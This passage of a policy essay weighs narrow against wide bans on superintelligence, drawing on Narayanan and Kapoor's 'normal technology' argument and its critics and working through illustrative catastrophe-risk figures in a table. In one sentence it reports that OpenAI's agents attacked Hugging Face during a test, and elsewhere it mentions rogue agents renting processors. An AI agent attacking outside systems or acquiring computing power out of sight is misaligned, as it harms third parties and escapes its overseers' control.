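Some critics oppose both bans and would rather regulate what people do with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they see little sense in a law based on it.

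Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improvements in AI methods from the spread of useful applications. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to produce large productivity gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI makes important decisions, and they want governments to regulate new uses as they appear. For example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including automatic pauses, after the 2010 Flash Crash, when share prices briefly collapsed and automated trading probably played a part.

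For catastrophic risks, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommends resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, for example through DNA screening and quicker security fixes. It describes attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading as "brittle" because they rely on a single barrier, whereas resilience distributes defences across society so that one failure does less damage. The essay also warns that governments may be forced into harsher and less effective controls later if they neglect resilience.

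This approach works well against biological and cyber attacks, because the defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Rules on how AI is used can also address job losses and automated welfare decisions, which a test of a model's intelligence would miss.

This argument is less convincing for autonomous agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when companies deploy AI, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A rule about how customers may use AI would not have prevented the attack. Slow adoption also gives little protection against attackers. A hospital may spend months testing an AI system before using it, while a criminal can download ARTEX and try it the same day.

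AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the wider theory, including its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling AI without making its goals safe. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research suggests that adoption can be very fast in a company that builds AI and wants to use it. This is evidence from only one company, in the industry most favourable to fast adoption, but that industry is also where a rapid step to superintelligence would start.

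A government that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's advice could still ban superintelligence in case they are wrong. They would object that drastic measures do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A ban that left human-level AI alone would do less of that harm, so their objection is stronger against a wide ban than a narrow one. Enforcing either ban could also concentrate power in the government.

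### How much risk would be left?

To illustrate what a narrow ban might achieve, suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and permitted AI carries a 4% risk. The 4% figure is a guess, but the 10% figure is plausible. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task.

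A narrow ban cuts the risk from superintelligence to 2%, allowing for cheating and mistakes, and leaves the risk from human-level AI unchanged. A wider ban cuts both risks to 2%. The table also includes a case in which the narrow ban makes human-level AI so much more dangerous that the total risk does not fall.

| | No ban | Narrow ban | Narrow ban that backfires | Wider ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
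| Risk from superintelligence | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk from other AI | 4% | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| Total | 14% | 6% | 14% | 4% |
| Other AI's share of the total | 29% | 67% | 86% | 50% |

Adding the risks is a reasonable approximation when they are small. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe without a ban would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 13.6%.

The narrow ban raises permitted AI's share of the total risk from 29% to 67% by reducing the risk from superintelligence, without making permitted AI more dangerous. The ban would fail to reduce the total risk only if it also added 8 percentage points to the risk from permitted AI, which would triple that risk.

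These totals count every catastrophe equally. Humanity might be able to recover from some catastrophes but not others. If all of the superintelligence risk were irreversible, but only one of the four percentage points of risk from permitted AI were, a narrow ban would cut the irreversible risk from 11% to 3%. Counting only irreversible harm makes the narrow ban look better, but it ignores the people who would die in a catastrophe that humanity survived.

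A ban could increase the risk from the systems it still allows if companies moved their money and researchers into them. Aguirre expects this shift and mostly welcomes it. He suggests that a developer might use half of its limited computing power for general training and the other half to make the model exceptionally good at a few tasks. The result could be very useful if those tasks were translation and protein design for medicine, but if they included hacking, the ban would have encouraged companies to build models that make cyberattacks easier.

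Legislators who had just passed a well-publicised ban might also feel that they had dealt with AI and put off duller work, such as rules on DNA screening. There is no direct evidence of how likely this is, and the debate over a ban could equally make them pay more attention.

A long ban would also give permitted AI more time to cause harm. Suppose the 4% covers the ten years before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and that a safe superintelligence would then have removed the danger from lesser systems. If the ban extended those ten years to thirty and the risk stayed the same in each decade, the permitted risk would rise to 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, which would cancel nearly all of the ban's benefit. Assuming constant risk is pessimistic, because it means that thirty years of work on vaccines, security and monitoring would achieve nothing.

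Other effects of a ban would reduce the risk it permits. Rules that slowed AI research would slow improvements in AI's hacking and biology skills, giving defenders longer to prepare. Governments that tracked chips to enforce the ban could notice a large fleet of rogue agents renting processors. Miotti thinks this tracking is feasible because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, only ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. But he warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

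The choice also depends on each ban's chance of adoption. In the example, the narrow ban removes 8 points of risk and the wider one 10, so the wider ban is the better choice only if its chance of adoption is more than 80% of the narrow ban's. If the narrow ban had a 30% chance, the wider one would need more than 24%. That threshold would fall to about 22% if the extra safety margin also cut the superintelligence risk to 1%, and it would rise if the calculation included the medical and economic benefits that a wider ban would give up.

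Governments could also pass the narrow ban and regulate the AI it permits through separate laws. If DNA screening, stricter security rules and independent checks on AI agents halved the risk from that AI, the total risk would fall to 4%, the same as under the wider ban, and human-level AI would remain legal.
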